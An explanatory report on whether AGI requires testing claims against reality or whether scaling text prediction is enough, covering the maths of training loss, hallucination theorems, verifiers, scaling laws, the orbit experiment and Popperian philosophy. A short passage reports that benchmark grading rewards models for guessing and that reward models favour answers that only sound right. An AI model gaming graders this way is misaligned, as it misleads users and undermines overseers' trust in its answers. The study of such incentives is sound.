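# Does artificial general intelligence require testing knowledge against reality, or is scaling generation enough?

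## What is in dispute, and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. Many attempts to build one start from a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. These models write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Researchers disagree about what would turn fluent text into reliable knowledge. Some expect scaling to do it. They mostly mean training larger models on more data with more computing power, though scaling can also mean using more computing power on each answer. Others think a generally intelligent system must be able to test its claims against facts outside itself. A third group takes a middle position and sees these tests as one more thing that developers can scale.

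### How a language model produces text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, software splits a vast body of mostly human writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is zero if p was 1, about 0.69 if p was 0.5, and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. The program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next stretch. The penalty does not measure whether the text is true. Every correction at this stage comes from a mismatch between tokens, as Thomas (2025) points out in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*.

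To generate text, the trained model computes a probability for each possible next token after a user's prompt. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers.

Suppose a user asks a model for a new alloy stronger than steel. The model lists metals and proportions and says the result is stronger than steel. Similar claims in materials journals are mostly true because someone tested the metal, by pulling a bar of it out of shape, before writing them. The model has learned how such claims are written, and probably a good deal of metallurgy too, but nobody has tested this alloy.

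A plausible sentence can be false even if every sentence in the training text was true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version of this. They divide all plausible strings of text into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume training text without errors. They then use the model as a judge, which accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The judge faces a mixture, half of it valid strings and half random errors. The theorem reads:

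generation error rate ≥ 2 × (the judge's misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining normally keeps small, and |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. Birthdays are the clearest case, since each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones, and no pattern predicts which is correct. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and his co-authors asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates.

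The theorem does not make errors unavoidable, since a model could always answer "I don't know", although it would then fit the training text badly. Unlike a birthday, an alloy's strength follows physically from its composition and processing, so a model may have learned enough of the pattern to answer correctly. But the user can't tell from the wording whether an answer is right.

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors, but this stage has its own bias. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, so Kalai and colleagues argue that a model tuned to do well on them scores higher by guessing. Developers also use reward models, which are trained to predict what people will prefer, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) warns that these can favour answers that merely sound right. The survey *Large Language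 Models Hallucination* (2025) adds that pretraining supplies too few negative examples, which would help a model give plausible falsehoods a lower probability; tests produce many such examples.

### Tests and verifiers

In this report, validated knowledge means a claim that has survived a test that could have shown it false, and that remains available for later use. The claim that a metal is "stronger than steel" is too vague to test, because some steels are several times stronger than others, and strength may mean resistance to bending, breaking or wear. The claim that the metal has a higher yield strength at room temperature than a specific grade of steel can be tested, because a machine can pull a bar of each and record the stress at which it permanently deforms.

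An external test is a check whose result does not depend on the model's own judgement, such as running a program, checking a formal proof or pulling the bar. Only the last is an empirical test, in which the result comes from observing the physical or social world. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, distinguish mathematical questions from claims about the world. Whether a program returns a given output for a given input within a set number of steps is a mathematical question, and so is whether a script is a proof of a given sentence. Each check ends after a bounded number of steps, and its verdict holds however the candidate was produced. They argue that no such verifier can exist for claims about the world, because the world, rather than a mathematical definition, determines the right answer. A machine can check that a conclusion follows from the recorded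 data, but that check does not establish that the data represent the world correctly.

Their standard is certainty, but scientists work with less. Tensile tests on five bars of an alloy will expose most false claims about it, but won't guarantee that a remaining claim is true. So an external test need not be exact. A verifier is anything that scores candidate answers. An exact verifier accepts only correct candidates and rejects only wrong ones, and every other verifier is approximate.

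| Check | What settles the result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The rules of a formal system | The formal statement differs from the one intended |
| Running a program on test cases | Execution of the program | The cases miss a fault |
| Comparison with a stored answer | An answer key | The key is wrong |
| Pulling a metal bar | The metal | Impure sample, faulty instrument, too few bars |
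| Human rater | A person's judgement | Fluency passes for accuracy |
| Second model as judge | That model's judgement | Both models share a mistake |

A check can be exact only about a particular question. A proof checker can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) therefore adds three checks for translated theorems: a check of meaning by language models, a numerical check, and a check for proofs that succeed only vacuously. Similarly, passing every test case shows only how a program behaves on those cases. If the cases are weak, a system that uses them to select answers will optimise for a flawed target, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) acknowledges of its own method.

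Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, say a verifier should be accurate, take far fewer resources to run than generating a candidate does, and stay accurate when a system is trained intensively to pass its checks. They say proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games meet all these conditions, while human raters, reward models and model judges fail under enough training pressure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), by contrast, calls expert review the "gold standard", although it puts it last in a table that is supposed to be ordered by reliability. This inconsistency is understandable, because a compiler returns the same verdict every time but only on a narrow question, while an expert can judge whether the answer is what the user needed but may be wrong.

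### Four places for a test

A test can serve as a training signal. Before release, the developers have the model propose thousands of alloys, score each proposal, and adjust the model's parameters to make proposals like the high-scoring ones more likely. When automatic external tests supply the scores, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The resulting model should propose better alloys in general, but any new alloy it proposes to a user after release will still be untested.

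A check while answering addresses that gap. In *Agentic Additive Manufacturing Alloy Evaluation* (2025), a language model lists candidate alloys with the desired properties, then calls thermodynamic software to work out under which 3D-printing conditions the metal would fail to fuse. The software's result is external to the model, but it is a calculation, limited by the program's equations and database. The system described in *Autonomous Multi-objective Alloy Design through Simulation-guided Optimization* (2025) also uses physical experiments. A language model draws candidates from the literature and handbooks, physics-based simulation guides the search among them, and experiments then verify the outcome. One of its two case studies sought a light, high-strength alloy, which is close to what the imaginary user wanted. The accuracy a model gains when a verifier filters its answers can be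 measured, and is called the generation-verification gap.

If the bar bends too early, the system can drop the alloy and propose another, but the failure usually leaves no trace in the model after the session ends, because errors made while answering do not normally change its parameters. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says that today's AI has a "goldfish brain" (heise online, *Google DeepMind CEO*). A test leads to lasting learning only if the system keeps the result and works differently afterwards. *Phronix* (2026) describes a design for agents (programs in which a model carries out multi-step tasks) that does this with a store outside the model. A prediction enters the store only after a deterministic validator has confirmed it and the system has made any required correction. Later tasks can then run it as code. It is disputed whether such a store amounts to learning. Thomas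 requires that knowledge become durably embedded in the system's internal state, and he classes added external memory as a change that engineers make from outside.

Finally, claims can be tested outside the AI system. A second laboratory casts the alloy from the published recipe, reviewers look for flaws in the method, and a standards body decides whether builders may rely on the metal. Reddy M and Karmakar describe science as an institution that accepts a claim because it comes with the material needed to check it, regardless of who approves of it. Within such institutions, a model that tests nothing can still contribute to validated knowledge, much like a theorist who never enters a laboratory. But it is then unclear what "system" means in the definition of AGI. A model that needs a laboratory and its staff to find out which of its claims are true has not shown that it could find this out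 without them.

### Three claims that people run together

The boldest claim is that AGI is impossible in principle without tests, however much text and computing power a system has. A single AGI built without tests would refute this claim. Its defenders cannot prove it by listing the failures of today's systems, so they need an argument from the nature of knowledge. Thomas comes closest to offering one. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch in holding that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, and he argues that passive observation cannot reveal some whole classes of error. But he does not require an experiment every time. He says a system can learn from inconsistencies found by reasoning alone, as well as from failed predictions and missed goals.

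A much weaker claim is that AGI without tests is possible but impractical. Reddy M and Karmakar observe that recent gains have concentrated in mathematics, code and formal proof, where cheap and accurate verifiers exist, and they call the shortage elsewhere the field's binding constraint. In their mathematical model, though, a mediocre verifier can still pick out a good answer if the system generates enough candidates. The expense rises steeply, but the task remains possible. The model is idealised, and their own experiments contradicted some of its numbers. Evidence about prices and rates of progress bears on this weaker claim, but not on the claim that AGI without tests is impossible.

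One can also accept that AGI needs tests but argue that present training already supplies them. Whether it does is a factual question, and the answer depends on which tests count. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the checks one project used for training rewards and evaluation. A maths program checks whether two expressions are equivalent, and generated code has to pass its test cases. For medical and graduate-level science questions, a small language model checks whether the answer agrees with a stored one. None of these checks involves examining a patient or running a laboratory experiment, though they may pass on the results of observations that people made earlier.

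### What counts as AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of concepts, ranging from doing most human professions as well as a typical person to making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The choice of concept already affects claims about when AGI arrives. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). A month later, Hassabis still put it two to three years away (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). The two men are using different definitions. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Hassabis requires the full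 range of human cognitive abilities.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition in terms of competence. It describes an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and breaks these down into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each, including reasoning, mathematics and working memory. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories, which is one of the ten abilities, so a system that cannot learn after its training can reach at most 90 per cent. The definition requires lasting learning, but it hardly requires testing knowledge against reality, since remembering the plot of a film meets part of the memory requirement.

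Thomas instead defines AGI as a system capable of "the unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge". He uses "explanatory knowledge" to mean knowledge that arises through conjecture, criticism and error correction, and that accounts for observations by describing mechanisms nobody sees directly.

The claim that AGI is impossible without testing is far easier to defend under Thomas's definition, which demands new explanatory knowledge, than under one based on competence. Much of what a well-educated adult knows has already survived other people's tests and been written down. To defend the claim in the competence sense, one would have to show that no model could absorb enough of that record to do the work, which gets harder to argue as new models do more of it. If AGI must create new explanatory knowledge, the record cannot contain the answer in advance, and criticism is part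 of what "explanatory knowledge" means. The claim is then nearly true by definition, which makes it safer but less informative.

The claim that general intelligence requires testing does not become wholly true by definition, because someone can make a discovery without running a new experiment. Hassabis has proposed what he calls the Einstein Test: train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system could pass without running any experiments. The examiners would recognise the right theory because a century of observations has supported it, but they would have no such evidence for judging a theory that nobody has yet tested.

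## The view that prediction at sufficient scale is enough

Hassabis's Einstein Test would require a system to get from the written record of 1911 to a new theory by reasoning alone. Some researchers have argued that a model could acquire that sort of ability just by learning to predict the record, with enough training. On this view the model doesn't need a laboratory, because it can't predict what people write without learning a great deal about the world they describe.

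### Why prediction might require understanding

The best-known statement of the argument is in *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*, a 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, where Sutskever said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". For example, a laboratory report might give a metal bar's width and thickness and the load at which it began to deform permanently, then state its yield strength. A model that has learned only typical yield strengths will spread its probability over hundreds of plausible figures, whereas one that can divide the load by the cross-sectional area can put nearly all its probability on the right figure, so its prediction loss will be much lower.

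Patel objected that a system trained to imitate people could at best match them. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, the model might be able to extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), prompted by OpenAI's GPT-3, had already set out a longer version of the argument. It follows a model through training and measures the penalty in bits per character (−log₂ p). A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines. People doing the same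 task get to about 0.7.

Branwen attributes the remaining gap to everything the model still gets wrong, such as writing that ice cream will melt in a freezer or bringing a dead character back to life. These mistakes are rare, so they barely affect the average. Even choosing "he" and "she" correctly, rather than at random, lowers it by less than 0.02 bits per character. But by this stage the model has learned everything easier, so any further improvement has to come from things like logic and a grasp of cause and effect.

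He admits he had long found this argument logically sound but unconvincing, like a magic trick. He thought that learning to reason this way might take more text than exists, or that a model might go on absorbing surface facts forever. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, even though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

The other thing that impressed him was how regular the progress had been. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published what became known as scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's average penalty to its size, its data and its computing power. The version Branwen uses for computing power is

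loss ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second). GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more would give 1.24. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about a tenth, which is expensive but predictable, and companies could plan around it. The formula does not say which abilities appear at a given loss. Branwen put that question to himself in the essay and answered "I don't know".

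Branwen and Sutskever, the two most quoted sources for the view that prediction alone is enough, did not claim that predicting text would be the whole of AGI. Branwen called GPT-3 "Not the whole picture, but a big part", and imagined a much larger successor at the core of an agent that also planned and learned from rewards. Sutskever thought it quite likely that AGI would not take exactly the same form as the models of 2023. He also told Patel that if these models disappointed economically, his best guess was that the reason would be poor reliability, because people would still have to double-check every answer.

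### Experiments that the model can only read about

During pretraining, a model takes no part in the events described in its data, so it is never exposed to the consequences of its own claims. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, considers this a basic limit. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes his argument that a system that only optimises some property of observed data, "making no reference to the world outside the data", can learn associations but not the effects of actions.

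Suppose careful foundries add a trace element to their steel and cool it slowly, and 90 per cent of their bars pass a strength test. Careless foundries do neither, and 30 per cent of their bars pass. The element might strengthen the steel, or slow cooling might do so while the element has no effect. Both explanations predict the same records, however many bars the foundries make. They differ only about what would happen if a careless foundry started adding the element and changed nothing else. Its pass rate would rise to 90 per cent if the element strengthens the steel, and stay at 30 per cent if slow cooling does. Training a larger model on more records of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

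But people also write down what happened when they changed something on purpose. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. Metallurgy journals describe thousands of interventions, usually with an explanation. If anyone has run a controlled trial of the trace element, the result may well be in the model's training data.

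The researchers also tested whether a passive learner could pick up the method of experimenting as well as the results. Their simplest environment had five variables, A to E, with randomly generated causal links between them. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed what changed, and used what it found to choose the best action for raising a target variable. The researchers then trained an agent only to imitate recordings of the expert. In all the recordings, D had no influence on E, even indirectly.

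In the test, the agent could choose its own actions, and its task was to raise E in environments where D strongly influenced E. It earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, five of them relevant, the agent correctly experimented on combinations of variables that it had never seen the expert test.

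The last experiment used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. In the prompt's four worked examples, the answer was always one of two properties, while in the test it was the third. The model succeeded, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

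This is good evidence against the idea that a passive learner can never acquire causal methods. It is weaker evidence that passive learning is enough, because the agent had learned how to find out whether D affects E but still had to run the experiment. A follow-up confirmed that the agent needed to change the variables during the test, not just watch them. The environments were also small, and the recordings came from an expert who experimented almost perfectly, whereas scientific papers are much messier examples to learn from.

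### What a perfect predictor of text would write

The training penalty shows more precisely what scale can and cannot buy. Let p(x) be the frequency of a passage x in the body of writing that the training text samples, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. Since −log q = −log p + log(p/q), averaging over the text gives

average penalty = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain even for someone who knew every frequency exactly. D(p‖q) is the divergence of the model from the text, the extra penalty the model incurs because its probabilities differ from those frequencies. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the probabilities and frequencies match. Training cannot change H(p), so a larger model or more computing power can only reduce D(p‖q). A model with zero divergence would match the text perfectly, including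 its mistakes.

Suppose 70 per cent of the passages about some question give the same wrong answer and the rest give the right one. The best possible predictor assigns the wrong answer a probability of 0.7, and its average penalty is 0.61. A model that assigned the right answer a probability of 0.99 would have an average penalty of 3.23. So training favours the model that repeats the error 70 per cent of the time. If that model always picked the most probable answer instead of drawing at random, it would repeat the error every time.

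Branwen's partial answer to this is that "truth is one and error many". When writers make different mistakes, each mistake gets only a small share of the probability, so the right answer can be the most probable one even if most writers are wrong. True statements also tend to support one another, so a model that has learned some physics can use it to predict many texts. This argument works for independent mistakes but doesn't help much with mistakes that people copy from each other.

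A better reply is that the model can learn to distinguish careful writers from careless ones. Suppose three-quarters of the passages come from careless writers, who are wrong 90 per cent of the time, and a quarter from careful ones, who are wrong 10 per cent of the time. The overall error rate is still 70 per cent. But a model that can infer the kind of writer from the preceding text cuts its average penalty from 0.61 to 0.33, so training strongly favours learning the difference. A user can then start the prompt in the manner of a careful writer and get the wrong answer only one time in ten. Sutskever extends the same idea to an imaginary person with more insight than the best writers in the record.

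I think this reply answers the simple version of the objection, but the penalty still rewards a model for predicting what careful writers say, whether or not they are right. In 1975 most careful gastroenterologists blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. A model trained on everything written up to then, and prompted to write like the best of them, would probably have blamed acid and stress too. It might have proposed a bacterium if asked for unusual ideas, since pathologists had reported bacteria in the stomach long before. But little in the text would have shown that this idea was better than its other unusual ones. The evidence came in the 1980s, after Barry Marshall and Robin Warren cultured the bacterium from patients and Marshall drank some of it.

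*Innovation* (2026) uses a mathematical framework for hallucination from earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. Taken literally, this counts a true discovery as a hallucination. The simplification is reasonable for studying false birthdays, but a system creating new knowledge would have to tell a discovery from a fabrication, and the framework provides no way to do that.

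### Errors that scale removes, and errors it leaves

Falsehoods in the training text are only one source of error. Kalai and colleagues, whose theorem assumes error-free text, discuss several others, and scale affects them differently. Some errors occur because the model is too weak. Trigram models, which were standard in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it cannot distinguish whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the "she" and "he" versions of the sentence are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can get both right.

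Making a model larger does not always fix its errors, though. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". This is probably in part because it receives the word in chunks instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

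Other errors remain because the text lacks the information. When a birthday appears only once, training a bigger model on the same text doesn't help, and adding text helps only if it mentions that birthday again. A bigger model also can't decrypt a well-encrypted message, because doing so would take an impractical amount of computation.

A model can avoid such errors by declining to answer, so Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. For example, a system that answers from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. But their theorem implies that where facts follow no pattern, a model that makes no errors must be miscalibrated. Eliminating these errors therefore conflicts with the training objective that the scaling laws describe.

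One proposal is to change how developers grade answers. The instructions might tell a model to answer only if it is more than 90 per cent confident, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and nine deducted for a wrong answer. A model could then expect to gain points by guessing only if it was more than 90 per cent confident. This should make models more cautious, and larger models may also be better at judging their own confidence, but the grader must already have the right answers.

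### The orbit experiment

The case for scale also assumes that a model trained to predict well enough will learn the mechanism that produces the data, not just surface patterns. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on planetary orbits, where the mechanism is known. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, and his laws applied to far more than planets. The paper examined whether a model that could predict orbits had also learned Newton's laws.

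Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, converted the positions into 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further on examples of the force on a planet, and used software to find the formula that best fitted its answers. If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have picked up the force law easily. The software instead found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The software found Newton's law all five times when it was applied to the answers of a simple program that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

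The same researchers found a likely reason in the board game Othello. Models trained on sequences of moves nearly always chose legal ones. But when a model had to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move. Even so, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves was 96 per cent accurate at judging which colour had more pieces, compared with 75 per cent for one without that training.

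The orbits could also be predicted without Newton's law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so Kepler's ellipses fitted every orbit. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but that mass is so small that it hardly affects the planet's path. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by supplying two known force values from each test system. They also repeated the experiment on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong. Even so, a model might be more likely to learn Newton's law from data in which planets noticeably disturbed one another.

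*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers can learn the Newtonian model if their designers build in a few general assumptions, such as that space is smooth and that what happens next depends on the recent past. How much history a transformer takes in also affects which kind of model it learns. Training on orbit prediction can therefore produce the Newtonian model, but the researchers had to change the design to get it, and they knew which law they were looking for. The subtitle of *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), *Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics*, suggests that extra training of the kind Vafa and colleagues used may damage the knowledge it is meant to reveal.

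The model in the orbit experiment was tiny by commercial standards, so Vafa and colleagues also tested three large ones: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the force for ten of them, and asked it to predict the rest. They did not tell the models that the numbers to predict were forces. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in all three models' training text. The test was small and better models have since been released, so it would be worth repeating.

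### Marcus's criticism and Sutskever's second interview

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticized the scaling hypothesis for years. In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities that may stop holding, and that they don't measure comprehension. He wanted systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

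The essay's title now looks wrong. GPT-4 came out a year after it, and GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 against Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. His point about measurement has held up better, and Branwen had conceded much the same point when he said nobody could tell which abilities a lower loss would bring.

Sutskever has since moved somewhat toward Marcus's view. By November 2025, when he spoke to Patel again in *Ilya Sutskever*, he had left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He argued that pretraining will run out of data, and he did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

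His main complaint was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared current models to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, but is likely to have a worse career than a talented student who practised for 100. He noted that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt. He now expects a superintelligent system to resemble an eager student who learns on the job rather than a finished mind produced by pretraining. He has a company to promote that is betting on new ideas, but he was also at a company betting on scale when he expressed his earlier optimism.

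Progress continued after Sutskever said this. Within a year OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted Brockman's remark about the creation of AGI. If Sutskever meant that existing methods were nearly exhausted, the evidence so far is against him. But these gains do not show that prediction was enough, because developers had changed what they were scaling. Sutskever said in the same interview that, judging by what people were posting online, companies were already using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Finding out what prediction contributes by itself would require testing how much of the work a model of today's size could do straight after pretraining.

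## The view that general intelligence needs tests against the world

Some researchers expect a pretrained model of any size to fall short of general intelligence, because it cannot detect errors that its sources also contain. Philosophers of science came to a similar view of human knowledge decades before language models existed. Researchers who built game-playing programs came to it after seeing programs that had once imitated human players surpass them. The computer scientist Yann LeCun came to it by thinking about how animals and small children learn. They don't all mean the same thing by a test, and the philosophers require less contact with the world than the engineers do.

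### Conjecture and refutation

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934) that no number of successful tests can prove a general claim. If a foundry tests a thousand bars of an alloy and every one withstands 500 megapascals, the next might still bend at 400. A single bar that bends at 400 would refute the claim that they all withstand 500. Popper concluded that scientists guess at theories rather than derive them from observations. They then work out what a guess rules out and look for it. A theory that survives serious attempts at refutation is worth keeping for the time being, but it never becomes certain, and Popper thought it did not even become probable.

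Popper also denied that observation comes first. He once opened a lecture to physics students in Vienna by telling them to observe carefully and write down what they had observed, and they asked what he wanted them to observe.

Popper and David Miller put part of this into mathematics in 1983, and Thomas uses their result in his case against learning from passive observation. Let H be a hypothesis and E some evidence for it. H is logically equivalent to two claims taken together, "H or E" and "H or not E". The evidence already guarantees "H or E", so Popper and Miller said that whatever H adds to the evidence must lie in "H or not E". But

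P(H or not E) − P(H or not E | E) = (1 − P(H | E)) × (1 − P(E))

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so learning E never raises the probability of "H or not E" and usually lowers it. Suppose a metallurgist assigns a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that every bar of an alloy will pass a test (H), and 0.5 to the claim that the first bar will pass (E). When the first bar passes, the probability of H rises to 0.4. But the probability of "H or not E", which here means "if the first bar passes, they all will", falls from 0.7 to 0.4. On Popper and Miller's reading, the evidence made the hypothesis more probable only by confirming the part of it that the metallurgist had just observed.

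Richard Jeffrey and other critics replied that "H or not E" is an odd name for the part of H that goes beyond E, and most philosophers who work on probability still think that evidence can support a prediction. Thomas draws a narrower lesson, which doesn't depend on who was right. A system can't get a new hypothesis by shifting probability among the ones it already has, so it must be able to add variables, drop them and propose new mechanisms. That is true, but language models readily produce new hypotheses. The difficulty, as with the bacterial theory of ulcers, is knowing which of them deserve attention.

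In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell described the growth of knowledge as "blind variation and selective retention", in terms that a designer of machines could use. Something has to produce variations, something has to select among them consistently, and something has to preserve and copy the ones selected. By "blind" he meant that whatever produces the variations cannot know beforehand which will succeed, not that the variations are random. Any such knowledge it does have, he argued, comes from an earlier round of trial and error.

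Campbell also explained why selection need not always happen through direct trial in the world. An animal can avoid a cliff by seeing it, and a person can think through a plan and reject it without trying it. He called sight, thought and other substitutes for direct trial vicarious selectors. They work because evolution or experience has already shaped them, and they are less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. A trained model's estimates of plausibility could also be a vicarious selector, shaped by what people have written. They would then be useful for weeding out bad ideas, but least reliable on subjects nobody has written about, which is where new knowledge would have to come from.

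The physicist David Deutsch applied Popper's account to AGI in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. He is sure that AGI is possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical system, including a brain. But he thinks nobody will program an AGI without first understanding how people create explanations. He spends much of the essay arguing against the idea that thinking is extrapolation from experience. For example, he had seen calendars show a year beginning with 19 on thousands of occasions, but he was not surprised when the year 2000 arrived, and he expected a wait of 17,000 years before the next 19. His understanding of how calendars work outweighed all those observations.

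A language model wouldn't make the calendar mistake either, since its training data explains how calendars work. The example counts against a crude extrapolator, and a modern model is a much better one. Deutsch sets a more demanding standard in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he says that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is supposed to account for. In the Greek myth, winter comes because Persephone has to spend part of the year in the underworld and her mother grieves. Different gods and a different quarrel could explain a yearly winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is harder to replace, and it also implies that Australia has its summer in January.

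Deutsch treats observation as one kind of criticism among several. It becomes decisive when rival explanations have survived the other kinds and predict different results. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he gives the example of a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. The theory is testable, but he thinks it isn't worth testing because it doesn't explain how grass would cure a cold. His argument therefore shows that an AGI must be able to criticise its own guesses, but it shows that an AGI needs contact with the world only for questions that reasoning alone leaves open. Many such questions arise in metallurgy and medicine, but hardly any in arithmetic.

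### What a failed test leaves open

Popper's account makes refutation sound cleaner than it is. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a theory never predicts anything by itself, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to the whole of human knowledge in 1951. Let T be the theory, and let A₁ to Aₙ be the assumptions that the instruments work, the sample is pure and so on. A test has the form

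if T and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then O

If O does not occur, at least one of the statements before it is false, but we can't tell which from logic alone.

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN, 730 kilometres away, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. If correct, the result would have refuted a central claim of relativity. Within months, the team found a loose fibre-optic cable in its timing system. In an earlier case, beginning in 1968, the chemist Raymond Davis kept detecting only about a third of the neutrinos expected from the sun. Many physicists suspected either his equipment or the model of the sun. Both were fine, but the accepted theory of neutrinos was wrong, because neutrinos change from one type to another on the way and Davis's tank could detect only one type.

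Popper knew about this problem and advised scientists not to rescue a theory with changes that make it harder to test, and to test doubtful assumptions separately, as the OPERA team did with its timing. A tester also needs to estimate how likely each belief is to be true before the test. Suppose a metallurgist is 60 per cent confident that a trace element strengthens steel and 90 per cent confident that the testing machine works, and the test will fail if either belief is false. The chance of failure is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.46. After a failure, the probability that the theory is false is 0.40/0.46, about 87 per cent, and the probability that the machine is faulty is 0.10/0.46, about 22 per cent. (They add up to more than 100 because both could be wrong.) If the metallurgist had been only 50 per cent confident in the machine, a faulty machine would have been more likely than a false theory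 after a failure.

To learn from the failure, the metallurgist must already have a well-founded opinion about the machine, most of which came from manuals, teachers and colleagues. The Duhem-Quine thesis, as philosophers call it, is compatible with the claim that general intelligence needs tests, but it counts against the hope that tests could replace what a model learns from text.

### Knowledge that comes from other people

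A more direct objection is that people learn most of what they know from what others tell them. Nobody remembers being born, so people know even their own birthdays from their parents and a certificate. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that a person could not check that testimony is generally reliable without relying on more of it. If people can know things this way, it seems odd to deny that a model trained on the same testimony could too.

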